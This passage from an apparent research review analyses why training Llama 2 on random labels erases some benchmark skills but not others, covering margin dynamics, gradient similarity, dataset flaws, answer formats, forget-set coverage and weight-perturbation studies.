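| 4 | 0.98 | −0.48 | −0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | +0.38 | −0.12 |

Suppose each epoch moves the margin by a fifth of the push. With random labels, a question's margin takes about 58 epochs to fall from 4 to 0.4 and another 46 to fall to 0.04. On average, the margin approaches zero but never crosses it. After the first 58 epochs, confidence has dropped from 98% to 60%, but the model still gives the right answer the higher probability, so its measured accuracy is unchanged.

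Something else has to flip the answer, and on the trained questions it is the randomness of the labels. Near zero, each label moves the margin up or down by about 0.1 in this example, and over many epochs these moves add up to swings of around 0.3 on either side. The model then ranks the wrong answer higher about half the time, as expected if it is guessing.

New questions receive no labels, so their margins cross zero only if training on the other questions disturbs them. The disturbance could be a shift that many questions share, which would overturn the answers with the smallest margins. It could also be noise that differs in size and direction from one question to the next. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, accuracy falls to about 60% on a task where every margin is 0.5, but only to 93% on a task where every margin is 3. In the confidence explanation,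 the difference in margins alone produces this difference in accuracy, whatever the source of the noise.

The calculation also shows why the flipped-label control counts against the possibility that forgetting did generalise on tasks like ARC Easy but shrank the margins without lowering accuracy. In the example above, flipped labels reduce the trained question's margin from 4 to zero in about 25 epochs and to about −2.6 by epoch 100, when the model prefers the wrong answer with 93% confidence. If the margins on new questions had closely followed those on trained ones, they would have fallen below zero too, and accuracy would have dropped well below 50%. Accuracy held up on the resistant tasks, so the margins there cannot have moved together closely. The model may still have lost some confidence on the new questions, but only published margins would show how much.

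The single-margin model works less well for individual questions. It implies that starting margins of 2, 4 and 6 reach a confidence of 0.6 after about 35, 58 and 78 epochs, so initial confidence should predict the order of forgetting quite well, at least on trained questions. Chance differences in how often the right answer came up as the label would spread otherwise identical margins by about 0.7 after 50 epochs, which is too little to hide a difference of 2 or 4 in the starting margins. It would be enough to hide smaller differences if the first round of training had left nearly all the questions with similar, high margins, and the null result for individual questions may partly reflect this. If the margins were not that similar, the model must be missing something important, and the obvious candidate is the influence of the questions on each other.

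### From trained questions to new ones

For each question, one can compute the gradient of its margin, which is a list with one number per weight, giving how quickly the margin changes as that weight changes. A training step on a question moves the weights along its gradient, by an amount proportional to the push. To find the effect on a new question, multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the products. The result is their *gradient similarity*, *K*. Adding the effects of all the training questions gives

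change in the new margin ≈ η × [push₁ × *K*(new, 1) + push₂ × *K*(new, 2) + …]

where η is the learning rate. If *K* is positive, a step that raises the margin on the trained question also raises it on the new one. If *K* is zero, the new question stays where it is, and if *K* is negative, it moves the opposite way.

This is a two-answer version of a formula that Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use to analyse how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on another. One of the effects they try to explain is that a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives the general form:

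Δ log *p*(observed example) ≈ −η × *A* × *K* × *G*

*G* is the model's prediction on the trained example minus its label, and it drives the update. *K* is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures gradient similarity. *A* depends only on the observed example and keeps its probabilities summing to 1. It shifts the log-probability of every answer by the same amount, so it cancels out of a margin. The formula is a first-order approximation whose error grows with the square of the learning rate.

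Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, a classifier gives more probability to "4" when it sees a 9, which looks similar, but its predictions for a 0 barely change. He also splits the change in the model's prediction for an example over an epoch into the effect of that example's own label and the combined effect of all the other examples. In an artificial dataset with some wrong labels, the model's prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the answer implied by its neighbours and only later towards its own label. A new question has no label in the training data, so the change in the model's prediction for it depends entirely on its neighbours.

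Applying the formula to language models is more complicated because an answer usually consists of several tokens, each with its own probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to a related kind of spillover, in which a model that should refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones, and uses only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable. The two-answer version here simplifies even more. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to produce whole answers, which raises the probability of both candidates relative to all other text. They also capped the size of the gradient, which mostly affects the large steps that come from a wrong label on a question the model answers confidently, so random labels would reduce high margins more slowly than the formula implies.

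In one extreme case, the gradients of all the questions are unrelated, so training on one question doesn't affect the others. Random labels make the model indifferent between the answers to each trained question but don't change its answers to new ones. The model has memorised 1,000 exceptions, and training on correct labels wouldn't affect new questions either.

If the gradients are all the same, every margin moves by the same amount, whether or not the question was in the training set. Suppose half the questions start at a margin of 4 and half at 0.4. Training lowers every margin by 2.2, to 1.8 and −1.8, at which point the pushes cancel. Accuracy is then 50% on trained and new questions alike, so by the usual measure the model has forgotten completely. But it is confidently right on the questions it used to be surest of and confidently wrong on the rest, so it isn't guessing. Zhang and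 colleagues' results differ, because their model gave near-random predictions on individual training questions and its initial confidence didn't determine which ones it lost.

### Why correct labels can generalise better

Real tasks lie somewhere in between. Suppose there are 1,000 trained questions, and the similarity between any two questions, trained or new, is 0.4% of a question's similarity to itself. Together, the other trained questions move a trained question four times as far as its own label does. A new question has no trained label of its own and is moved only by the trained questions, so it moves four fifths as far as the average trained question.

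In this example, the trained questions have an average margin of 1 after pre-training. Training on correct labels raises that average to 4, and training on random labels then brings all the trained questions' margins to zero. Three new questions, with margins of 2.5, 1 and −0.5 after pre-training, would change as follows. The last row shows the result if flipped labels brought the trained questions' average margin to −2 instead.

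| Stage | First question | Second question | Third question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2 of 3 |
| After correct labels | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3 of 3 |
| After random labels | 1.7 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 2 of 3 |
| After flipped labels instead | 0.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | 1 of 3 |

Correct labels seem to generalise better than random ones even though the similarities are the same at every stage. Training on correct labels keeps pushing in one direction until the trained questions have high margins, which also moves the third question's margin past zero. Training on random labels reverses that gain, but its average push stops once the model is indifferent on the trained questions. On new questions, the model keeps most of the preferences it had before any fine-tuning, with smaller margins. The randomness of the labels contributes little to the difference, because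 over 1,000 questions the systematic part of the push grows 1,000-fold, while the random part grows only by about the square root of that, or 32-fold.

In this model, forgetting should return a task to roughly the accuracy it had after pre-training, or lower if the questions are very similar. Accuracy would stay high on tasks the pre-trained model already did well and fall to chance on tasks where it was guessing. That fits the broad contrast between science questions and entailment, if the model learns entailment mostly in the first round. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) offers some support from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa did little better than chance on most tasks that compare two sentences, including QNLI, RTE and MRPC. In Zhang and colleagues' table, QNLI and RTE end at chance, but MRPC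 stays at 80%.

It would also mean that the ambiguity about when confidence is measured matters. Only the margins from pre-training survive in this model, so confidence measured on the pre-trained model should predict forgetting better than confidence measured after the first round, which includes gains that random labels will undo.

Two of the results don't fit the theory. First, the model kept part of what it had just learned on the in-between tasks. With fixed similarities, this can't happen once all the trained questions have reached indifference and training has had time to settle. The small steps of the second round might explain it, if the trained questions looked nearly random while many were still slightly above zero. The second result, from flipped labels, is harder to explain. In the last row of the table, flipped labels push accuracy below the pre-trained level, but the resistant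 tasks kept their accuracy. Those tasks could have very low gradient similarity, but then correct labels shouldn't have helped much on new questions either. This is a contradiction only for resistant tasks that gained a lot in the first round, such as twenty points rather than one.

The formula is also relevant to the strange results with labels from another task. Gradient similarity is symmetric for plain gradient descent, which Zhang and colleagues used. For the same push, steps on science questions therefore move entailment margins as far as steps on entailment questions move science margins. The effect on accuracy can still be asymmetric, because a shift that overturns many small margins on entailment may leave larger ones on science intact. This means the tested task can matter more than the training task. It is harder to explain why labels from another task would often cause more forgetting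 than a task's own, since questions from the same task should usually have more similar gradients.

### Whether the similarities stay fixed

The example with three questions assumed that *K* never changes, but *K* depends on the weights, which training alters. Malladi and colleagues tested how well this assumption holds for fine-tuning. They say that training shows "kernel behaviour" if a first-order approximation describes the change in the model's output well and the gradients stay about the same as before training. If both conditions hold, one can predict the result of fine-tuning from the similarities in the pre-trained model.

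They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples for each possible answer and five different samples of data per task. On 12 tasks, a classifier built only from the initial gradients did about as well as fine-tuning. Eight of these consistently showed kernel behaviour. They set the thresholds themselves, and these were fairly lenient. For example, the first-order approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The approximation worked best when the prompt turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank sentence, similar to those used in pre-training.

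Entailment tasks were the main exceptions. MNLI (Zhang and colleagues' MultiNLI), SNLI and QNLI consistently failed to show kernel behaviour, and RTE showed it only weakly. Malladi and colleagues partly blame their prompts, which produced some ungrammatical sentences, but they also write of "a deeper mystery" in how models learn entailment. The lack of kernel behaviour is a problem here because several of the tasks on which forgetting generalised best are entailment tasks. But it doesn't itself predict forgetting. MultiNLI and QNLI both lacked kernel behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues' model kept 79% accuracy on one and fell to 50% on the other.

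Zhang and colleagues also trained for much longer than any run in this test, with up to 1,000 questions and tens of thousands of steps. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the similarities remain stable during fine-tuning of a pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, provided that its layers are wide enough. This leaves open how wide the layers must be for a real model and a long run. Lee et al. (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that the influence of tokens on one another in language models changes in step with known stages of the models' development.

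Ren relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of similarities stays roughly the same even if their sizes change. In his digit classifier, the sizes changed a lot over 1,000 epochs, but the ranking was fairly stable after the first 30 or so. A stable ranking is enough to predict which new questions will move most, but not to explain the result in the table, which depends on the similarities being exactly the same for correct and random labels, so that the gains from one cancel the losses from the other. If the first round of training makes the questions' gradients less alike, training on random labels will affect other questions less than training on correct labels did, and the model will keep some of what it learned. That would explain the in-between tasks, but nobody has measured gradient similarity before and after each round.

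### Total variance as a stand-in for gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues measured the variance of a task's representations, not the similarity of its gradients. Variance can stand in for gradient similarity only if low variance means similar representations, and similar representations mean similar gradients.

The first of these steps is sound if the average squared length of the representations is the same for every task. The average product between the representations of two different questions is roughly that squared length minus the total variance. If the squared length is 100 for every task, a variance of 10 leaves an average product of 90 and a variance of 50 leaves 50, so lower variance means higher similarity. But a task with a squared length of 20 and a variance of 10 has an average product of 10. Its similarity relative to its squared length is only one half, the same as for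 the task with a variance of 50. Dividing the variance by the squared length would remove the problem.

The inference from representations to gradients is much weaker, because a margin depends on the answers as well as the question. This is easiest to see in the model's last set of weights, which turn the final representation into probabilities. Suppose two questions have identical representations and one-word answers. If "yes" is right and "no" is wrong for both, their gradients in these weights are the same. If "yes" is right for one and "no" for the other, the gradients are exact opposites, and a step that lowers the margin on one raises it on the other. If the questions have no answer words in common, the gradients don't overlap. The same spread of representations is therefore compatible with strong positive, strong negative or no gradient similarity in these weights. Earlier layers also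 contribute to gradient similarity, but the calculation there is less simple.

Tightly clustered representations could even work against generalisation on a yes/no task. If half the right answers are "yes" and half are "no", the training updates from the two halves will largely cancel wherever the model represents the questions alike. The observed correlation, if real, may therefore have a different cause. When a task's representations lie close together, the model has little basis for telling the "yes" questions from the "no" questions, so its margins will tend to be small. Low variance would then go with more forgetting for the same reason that low confidence does. Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely their two predictors correlate with each other, and 19 tasks would be too few to separate their effects if the correlation were strong.

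## Audits of the datasets: errors, shortcuts, small samples and answer formats

The explanations based on confidence and representations assume that benchmark accuracy measures the skill. If it doesn't, some of the differences between the 19 tasks may come from the questions and not from the model. The data could have two separate problems. The benchmark may be flawed, for example because its answer key contains mistakes or its wording gives answers away, in which case the published accuracies misstate how much the model forgot. Or the benchmark may be sound but supply a forget set that covers the skill badly, since 1,000 science questions touch only a small part of what a model knows about science. In that case the accuracies are right, but better-chosen questions might have removed the skill.

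### Wrong answer keys and giveaway wording

Suppose the answer key is wrong for a share *e* of the test questions, and these errors have nothing to do with which questions the model gets right. On the faulty questions, the model scores a point only when it picks the wrong answer. If its true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = ½ + (*a* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

Errors therefore shrink the above-chance part of the score by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. If 10% of the key is wrong, a true accuracy of 95% before forgetting is measured as 86%, and a true accuracy of 70% afterwards is measured as 66%. The forget gap drops from 0.20 to 0.16, so forgetting looks slightly more complete. The forget ratio stays at 0.56 because the factor cancels.

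Ordinary error rates can't produce differences as large as those between the tasks. If the model had kept a skill at 86% accuracy, the answer key would have to be wrong for about 42% of the questions to lower the measured accuracy to 56%, where MathQA ended. Errors in the training questions don't affect the second round, because its random labels are chosen without regard to the key. They affect the first round, and they weaken flipped labels, which are correct wherever the key is wrong.

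Giveaway wording is harder to dismiss. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced that collection, describes MultiNLI as crowd-sourced. A worker asked to contradict "The shop is open" may just write "The shop is not open". If many workers do this, a model can spot contradictions by looking for "not", without comparing the sentences. Random labels would then weaken one association that many questions share, and the model would fail on new questions too. It would seem to have forgotten entailment when it had only lost a cue. But a cue that the model learned firmly in pre-training could instead survive the random labels and keep accuracy high.

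Forgetting generalised better on ARC Challenge than on ARC Easy, which is some evidence against the idea that it generalises mainly because models lose surface associations. The compilers put a question in the Challenge set only if two simple programs had both failed on it, one that searched text for the answer and one that relied on which words tend to occur together. The Easy set contains the rest, so surface associations should help more there, and losing them should have made forgetting generalise better on that set. The comparison is rough because the Challenge questions are also harder and the model is probably less confident on them.

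The usual SciQ prompt puts a supporting passage before the question, and Zhang and colleagues class the task as reading comprehension. A model can often find the answer in the passage, so the 76% score after forgetting is poor evidence that it has retained the scientific knowledge.

QNLI has a documented flaw that probably doesn't matter here. According to *GLUE*, models could solve an early release of the task as an easier one than its designers intended. *FreeLB* (2019) describes tricks that were still necessary for a high QNLI score, including grouping the pairs that belong to one question and ranking them against each other. Llama 2 couldn't do this in the forgetting experiment because it saw one pair at a time.

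Comparing entailment tasks with one another gives the best argument that the datasets matter in some way. *CLUES* (2021), a benchmark for learning from few examples, leaves out most entailment tasks because results on them correlate strongly with results on MultiNLI. If these tasks test nearly the same skill, a property of that skill cannot explain why the model kept 79% on MultiNLI but fell to chance on RTE. Either the datasets differ in some relevant way, or the individual runs were noisy. Noise is a serious possibility, since the model forgot more of MultiNLI from 100 examples than from 1,000.

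### Overlap between training and test questions

If a question is in both the training and the test set, the model is trained on random labels for it, and forgetting it is wrongly counted as generalisation. Zhang and colleagues removed the repeated questions they found, but near-copies may remain, such as two questions about the same passage. Overlap of either kind would make forgetting look more general than it is, so it can't explain why the model kept its accuracy on ARC Easy.

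Overlap between validation and test data also affects the forget ratio. When a task had no validation set, the researchers used the test set to choose which fine-tuned version to keep. Keeping the version that happened to do best on the test questions overstates fine-tuned accuracy and so raises the ratio. A lucky gain of five points is common on a test of 60 questions but rare on one of 1,000.

### Small test sets

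GLUE and SuperGLUE keep most of their official test answers private so that research teams can't tune their models to them. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.wnli*, for example, provides 146 test items for WNLI without labels. Researchers who need labelled questions outside the training set have to use the development set, which has 71 questions for WNLI, 277 for RTE (also according to PyTorch), 56 for CB, 100 for COPA and 104 for WSC. Zhang and colleagues don't list the number of test questions for each task, but their tests on these five were probably this small.

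Suppose a model's true accuracy on CB has fallen to 0.60. The standard error of a measured accuracy is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

which is 0.065 for 56 questions and 0.015 for 1,000. A score below 0.50 is about one and a half standard errors away on the small test and more than six on the large one. At a single check, the model would drop below 0.50 with a probability of about 5% on 56 questions and practically never on 1,000.

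One dip ends the run, so the risk of stopping by chance grows with every epoch. If 100 checks are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of at least one dip on the small test is about 40%. After a dip, the experiment would record complete forgetting even though the model still answers 60% of such questions correctly.

The table gives 0.50 for CB, but this rule should produce a slightly lower figure. On 56 questions, the highest score below 50% is 27 right answers, or 0.48. The researchers may have recorded every run that crossed the threshold as 0.50, or they may have tested on a larger set.

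Chance dips may explain the results on CB and perhaps COPA, but they can't explain the overall pattern. ARC Challenge, BoolQ, CoLA and QNLI each have about 1,000 test questions, even after the cap, and all four ended at chance. The 100-example runs also used up to 100 checks, presumably on the same small test sets, and neither CB nor COPA dipped below 50% in those runs. More training evidently made some difference, even though the larger runs on these two tasks were much smaller than labelled. CB has only 250 training questions, so its "1,000-example" run had at most about 8,400 steps, a quarter of the full number.

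Small test size isn't correlated with forgetting across the tasks either. Four tasks have about 100 labelled questions or fewer. The model's accuracy ended at chance on two of them, CB and COPA, and stayed above chance on WNLI and WSC. It ended at chance on six of the other 15 tasks.

### Unequal answers

WSC may be a weaker counterexample than it seems. The right answer is "no" for 66 of its 104 questions, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.63. After forgetting, accuracy was also 0.63 with 100 training examples, and 0.66 with the larger set, which is only about three more correct answers. So the model might have lost the skill completely and still be counted as having kept part of it.

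This can happen because random labels on a yes/no task include "yes" and "no" equally often, whatever the original proportions, and so push the model towards giving both answers the same probability. The probabilities won't become exactly equal. If "no" remains slightly more probable on every question, the model answers "no" every time, and its accuracy equals the share of questions for which "no" is right.

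Whether that leftover preference is for "yes" or "no" determines how the experiment classifies the task. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA are grammatical, so a model that has lost the skill scores 69% if it always answers "yes" and 31% if it always answers "no". The 31% score ends the run and counts as complete forgetting. The forget gap treats 50% as chance in both cases. Reporting how often the model gave each answer, or averaging its accuracy on the "yes" questions and the "no" questions, would reveal the problem. On balanced tasks, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, so answering this way can't make a lost skill look retained.

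### The 97% on WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The model has to decide whether a version with the pronoun replaced follows from the original. For example, "Ruth was rich" follows from "Anna envied Ruth because she was rich" but not from "Anna envied Ruth although she was rich". *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which measured how well people do on GLUE, reports that no system on the public leaderboard at the time had done better than always giving the most frequent answer. It attributes this to the small training set (634 pairs) and to experts having carefully excluded simple statistical cues. *CLUES* leaves the task out as "small and noisy".

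Llama 2's 97% on WNLI is hard to explain by skill at working out what pronouns refer to, even though the model is far more capable than the systems of 2019. With that skill, it should have done better on WSC, which draws on the same source, even allowing for the different wording. Its WSC score was little better than it would have got by always giving the same answer. Memory of the sentences from pre-training is also a doubtful explanation, because the WSC sentences have been public for just as long.

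Chance can't explain the 97% score either. On 71 questions, that score means 69 right answers, which a model would essentially never get by guessing. The test might have been smaller if questions that also occur in the training set were removed, but a score that rounds to 0.97 requires at least 29 questions, still too many for guessing to explain the result.

The known quirk of the dataset should lower the score. *GLUE* calls the development set adversarial because some of its questions share their second sentence with a training question but have the opposite answer. A model that memorised "Ruth was rich" as true from a training question with "because" would get the development question with "although" wrong. Fine-tuning on the correct labels would then lead to low development accuracy, and the forgetting run might end at its first check.

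The figure may come from a mistake in handling the missing labels. Dataset software often fills in a placeholder where the official answer is private. If the scoring program treats that placeholder as a real answer, every question has the same correct answer, and a model with a slight preference for it can score close to 100% without any skill. That would fit both the high figure and the 0.97 from the 100-example run. But this is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues say only that they used the publicly provided sets, and the same mistake should have affected other tasks with private answers. A list of the model's answers to the WNLI questions would settle it. Until someone publishes one, it is safer to leave WNLI out of comparisons between tasks.

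### Answer formats

Further training can make a model fail a yes/no task by giving it a general preference for one answer. Suppose the model has a margin of 2 on every question of a balanced yes/no task, and training adds a preference of 3 for "yes". Its margin rises to 5 where the right answer is "yes" and falls to −1 where it is "no". Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although the model distinguishes the two kinds of question as well as before. Subtracting the preference would make every answer correct again. This failure doesn't arise on school science questions because the answer options change from one question to the next, for example from "carbon dioxide" and "helium" to "gravity" and "friction".

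The answer format is a property of the tested task, so this explanation would also fit the cross-task grid. Training on science questions gives the model no signal about whether to prefer "True" or "False". Their relative probability could shift as a side effect, and accuracy on entailment would then fall sharply without a similar fall in accuracy on science.

There is independent evidence that unlearning can be tied to particular answer words. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made two models forget facts about 200 well-known people, then asked for the facts in several formats. One unlearning method was refusal training, which teaches the model to decline such questions. Another was gradient ascent on ordinary text about the person. For Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, the probability of the right answer fell by these percentages:

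| Format of the test | Refusal training | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% | 42% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 49% |
| Multiple choice, answered with a letter | 6% | 20% |
| Direct question, answered character by character | 19% | 15% |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, the format used in training. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the model had to give the answer as an option letter or spell it out. In the other model, Mistral, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right letter by only 3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that such methods may suppress the words that appeared in training and leave the underlying knowledge in place.

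Forgetting also spread to people outside the forget set. Refusal training cut the probability of correct answers to direct questions about them by 48%, nearly as much as for people in the set. The training seems to have taught Llama 3 to refuse based more on a question's form than on whom it is about.

These results concern facts, and the tests used different formats from the training. In the 2024 experiment the formats were the same, so a mismatch can't explain why the model kept its skill on ARC Easy. The finding about answer words suggests that forgetting should generalise better on tasks with fixed answers, because every new question uses answer words that the model has already been trained on with random labels. When the answers differ from question to question, most new ones contain words that did not appear in that training.

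Zhang and colleagues used the default prompts of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a public program for testing language models. Thirteen of the 19 tasks use a few fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "True" and "False". The other six (PIQA, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MathQA, COPA and SciQ) have different answer texts for each question. The exact prompts may vary between versions of the program, but the kind of answer is unlikely to.

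| Answers | Tasks | Ended at chance | Average accuracy after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 13 | 6 | 0.645 |
| Different each time | 6 | 2 | 0.645 |

A larger share of the fixed-answer tasks ended at chance, as predicted, but the difference is so small for samples of this size that a split at least as favourable to the prediction would occur about half the time if format made no difference. The two groups also have the same average accuracy. Removing WNLI and counting WSC as forgotten would help the format explanation most, because both are fixed-answer tasks. Seven of the 12 remaining fixed-answer tasks would then count as forgotten, against two of the six other tasks. A split at least that favourable would still occur about 31% of the time if format made no difference.

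This is weak evidence against a format effect, because with eight tasks at chance, only the most extreme split (eight of 13 against none of six) would have been significant at the 5% level. Comparing tasks with similar formats is more informative. The two ARC sets share a format but ended 36 points apart. RTE and MultiNLI ended 29 points apart, although their formats differ only in that MultiNLI also allows "Neither". Format may contribute to forgetting on some tasks, but something else must cause differences this large between tasks with such similar formats.

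A better test would keep the questions and change only the answer format. ARC Easy could become a yes/no task, with questions such as "Do plants take in carbon dioxide to make sugar?" If accuracy then fell to chance under random labels, that would mean the original format had kept it above chance.

### Whether the forget set covers the skill

A forget set might miss much of what supports a skill, even if every benchmark were flawless. *What to Forget in Unlearning* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for memorised text. Someone who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song usually doesn't know which training documents taught the model its lyrics, and the official lyrics page may be only one of them. In one large training corpus, exact five-word matches covered 94% of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches came from at least 147 documents.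 The lyrics also appeared elsewhere on the web, in a computer program and a restaurant review.

The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 chart songs and 50 books. To test whether a model can reproduce a passage, the researchers give it 100 characters and calculate the probability that it generates the exact next 100. The passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand. Each unlearning request covers 50 works that the model can partly reproduce. A search method selects text for the forget set, and an unlearning algorithm trains the model on it. The researchers then count how many passages remain extractable, both from the 50 works and from works outside the request.

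When researchers used BM25, a standard keyword search, with an unlearning algorithm called SimNPO, the number of extractable passages from the requested works fell by 43.1% in OLMo-3-32B but by only 1.0% in the smaller OLMo-3-7B. The two models had different forget sets because the researchers drew each request from works that the particular model could reproduce. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% of the extractable passages from the requested works and 51.2% of its other extractable passages.

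Jha and colleagues also built forget sets directly from the passages they would test. Unlearning these sets removed at least 96% of the requested passages in all six models, but also between 72% and 100% of the extractable passages from other works. General ability, averaged over six standard benchmarks, fell by 0.9 points for both OLMo models but by 10.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 37.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

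A poor result may come from the unlearning method rather than the forget set. In three of the smaller models, SimNPO removed an average of 10.5% of the requested passages using the keyword-search forget sets. With the same sets, UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions, removed 98.2%, but it also removed 83.5% of the passages it should have kept. So the forget sets evidently contained enough for strong suppression. The method could also explain the poor result on ARC Easy, where Zhang and colleagues only tried training on random or flipped answers.

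All of this concerns verbatim text, where a request has a definite target and the relevant training documents contain its words, whereas a skill has no such text. The analogous explanation for skills, that 1,000 science questions leave out most of what a model draws on to answer a new one, fits the ARC Easy results poorly. New ARC Easy questions come from the same collection as the trained ones, so the forget set covers the test about as well as any sample of its size could. Training on correct labels for the same kind of questions improves accuracy on new ones. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions with random labels did not reduce accuracy on ARC Easy, although better coverage should have lowered it.

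The cross-task grid further weakens the coverage explanation. Science questions cover entailment about as poorly as a forget set can, but unlearning them made the model's answers on entailment random. Unless those runs started from a model that had never learned entailment, a forget set can destroy a skill without covering it.

How well a dataset covers a skill may matter more outside the benchmark. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about short passages, and after unlearning, the model scored at chance on new questions from the same dataset. It might still be able to answer similar questions about a rental contract, so a developer who wanted to remove the skill would need to test those too.

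## Perturbing the weights: are some capabilities fragile in themselves?

Forgetting may generalise on entailment because entailment is a fragile skill. This explanation is circular if the only evidence of fragility is that the model forgot the skill, so it needs a measure of fragility that involves no unlearning. Random changes to the weights can provide one, because they contain no information about any task.

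The fragility explanation gives two testable predictions. Random changes to the weights should do about as much damage as training on random labels when both move the weights equally far. The tasks that suffer most from random changes should also be the ones on which forgetting generalises best.

### Basins in the loss landscape

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added noise to chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a number for every weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, multiplied all the numbers by a small scale α, and added the results to the weights. Raising α moves the model further in the same random direction. Different random directions gave nearly identical results.

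They scored four capabilities: basic language ability on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), mathematics on GSM8K, programming on HumanEval, and safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse. On each, performance barely changed until α reached a certain size, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of stable performance a *basin*. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 up to an α of 0.0015. Programming declined as follows:

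| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for programming was narrower than the others, so Chen and colleagues expect later fine-tuning to damage programming first. They think pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities and later stages of training add narrower ones for particular skills. They also suggest that basins are wider for easier tasks, perhaps because training reaches flat regions sooner on them. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because safety training also comes late and its basin was as wide as the basic one in both models. The scoring may also contribute, since one wrong token can make a whole program fail, while an MMLU answer can be a single letter.

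The width of a basin also depends on the model. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much smaller than the basic one. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights had basins nearly twice as wide as the one with 7 billion, and the one with 0.5 billion had almost none. A capability that is fragile in one model but robust in another isn't fragile in itself.

### Random directions and fine-tuning directions

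Because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction, Chen and colleagues also tested directions produced by fine-tuning. They took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled it to the length of the random noise. Performance changed much as it did with random noise along the direction from an official fine-tuned version, which they treat as having training data similar to the original. The basin was narrower and its sides steeper along the direction from one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses that differs more from the original data. They also searched for the most damaging direction, along which every capability collapsed almost immediately.

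A model that tolerates random noise well may therefore still be damaged by training that moves its weights just as far. The distances suggest that this matters for the random-label experiment. The second round of training could move Llama 2's weights by at most about 3.3 units. Noise of scale α on *N* weights has a length of about α√*N*, which for Qwen2.5-7B at an α of 0.001 is about 84 units. This noise moved the weights about 25 times as far without lowering the HumanEval score.

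If Llama 2 is anywhere near as robust as Qwen, random noise of the same length as the second round's weight change would do almost nothing. Yet random labels brought eight tasks down to chance, so the direction of the change must have mattered. This comparison is rough, because the models differ and Llama 2's margins on entailment may be far smaller than Qwen's on any of these benchmarks. Still, it suggests that the strict version of fragility, in which any small change to the weights destroys the skill, is unlikely. A weaker version remains possible, in which the directions that fine-tuning usually takes easily disrupt some tasks, whatever task the training data come from.

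### Written answers and two-choice questions

Chen and colleagues note that basins appear mainly when the model must write out its answers. With likelihood-based scoring, performance changes smoothly as noise increases. Zhang and colleagues compared the likelihoods of two given answers, so there is no reason to expect their experiment to show a wide safe region with a sharp edge.

The earlier example of normally distributed noise in the margins can show how the type of answer makes this difference. Suppose a written answer has 100 tokens and is right only if the model still prefers the correct token at every position.

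| Standard deviation of the noise in each margin | Two-choice question, margin 0.5 | Two-choice question, margin 3 | Written answer, margin 3 at each of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 93% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 55% | 77% | 0% |

When the noise doubles from 1 to 2, accuracy on the written answer falls from 87% to almost zero, while accuracy on the two-choice question with the same margin falls by only seven points. Real written answers are less brittle than in this calculation. Chen and colleagues saw models change their wording inside a basin and still reach the right answer, so they argue that basins are more than an effect of scoring. But in the calculation, a two-choice task with small margins has no basin. It loses accuracy from the start, so a fragile task would decline gradually rather than collapse.

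### Longer pre-training

Fragility may also depend on the length of pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version did about 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and 2% worse on ARC. The paper found no such reversal in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

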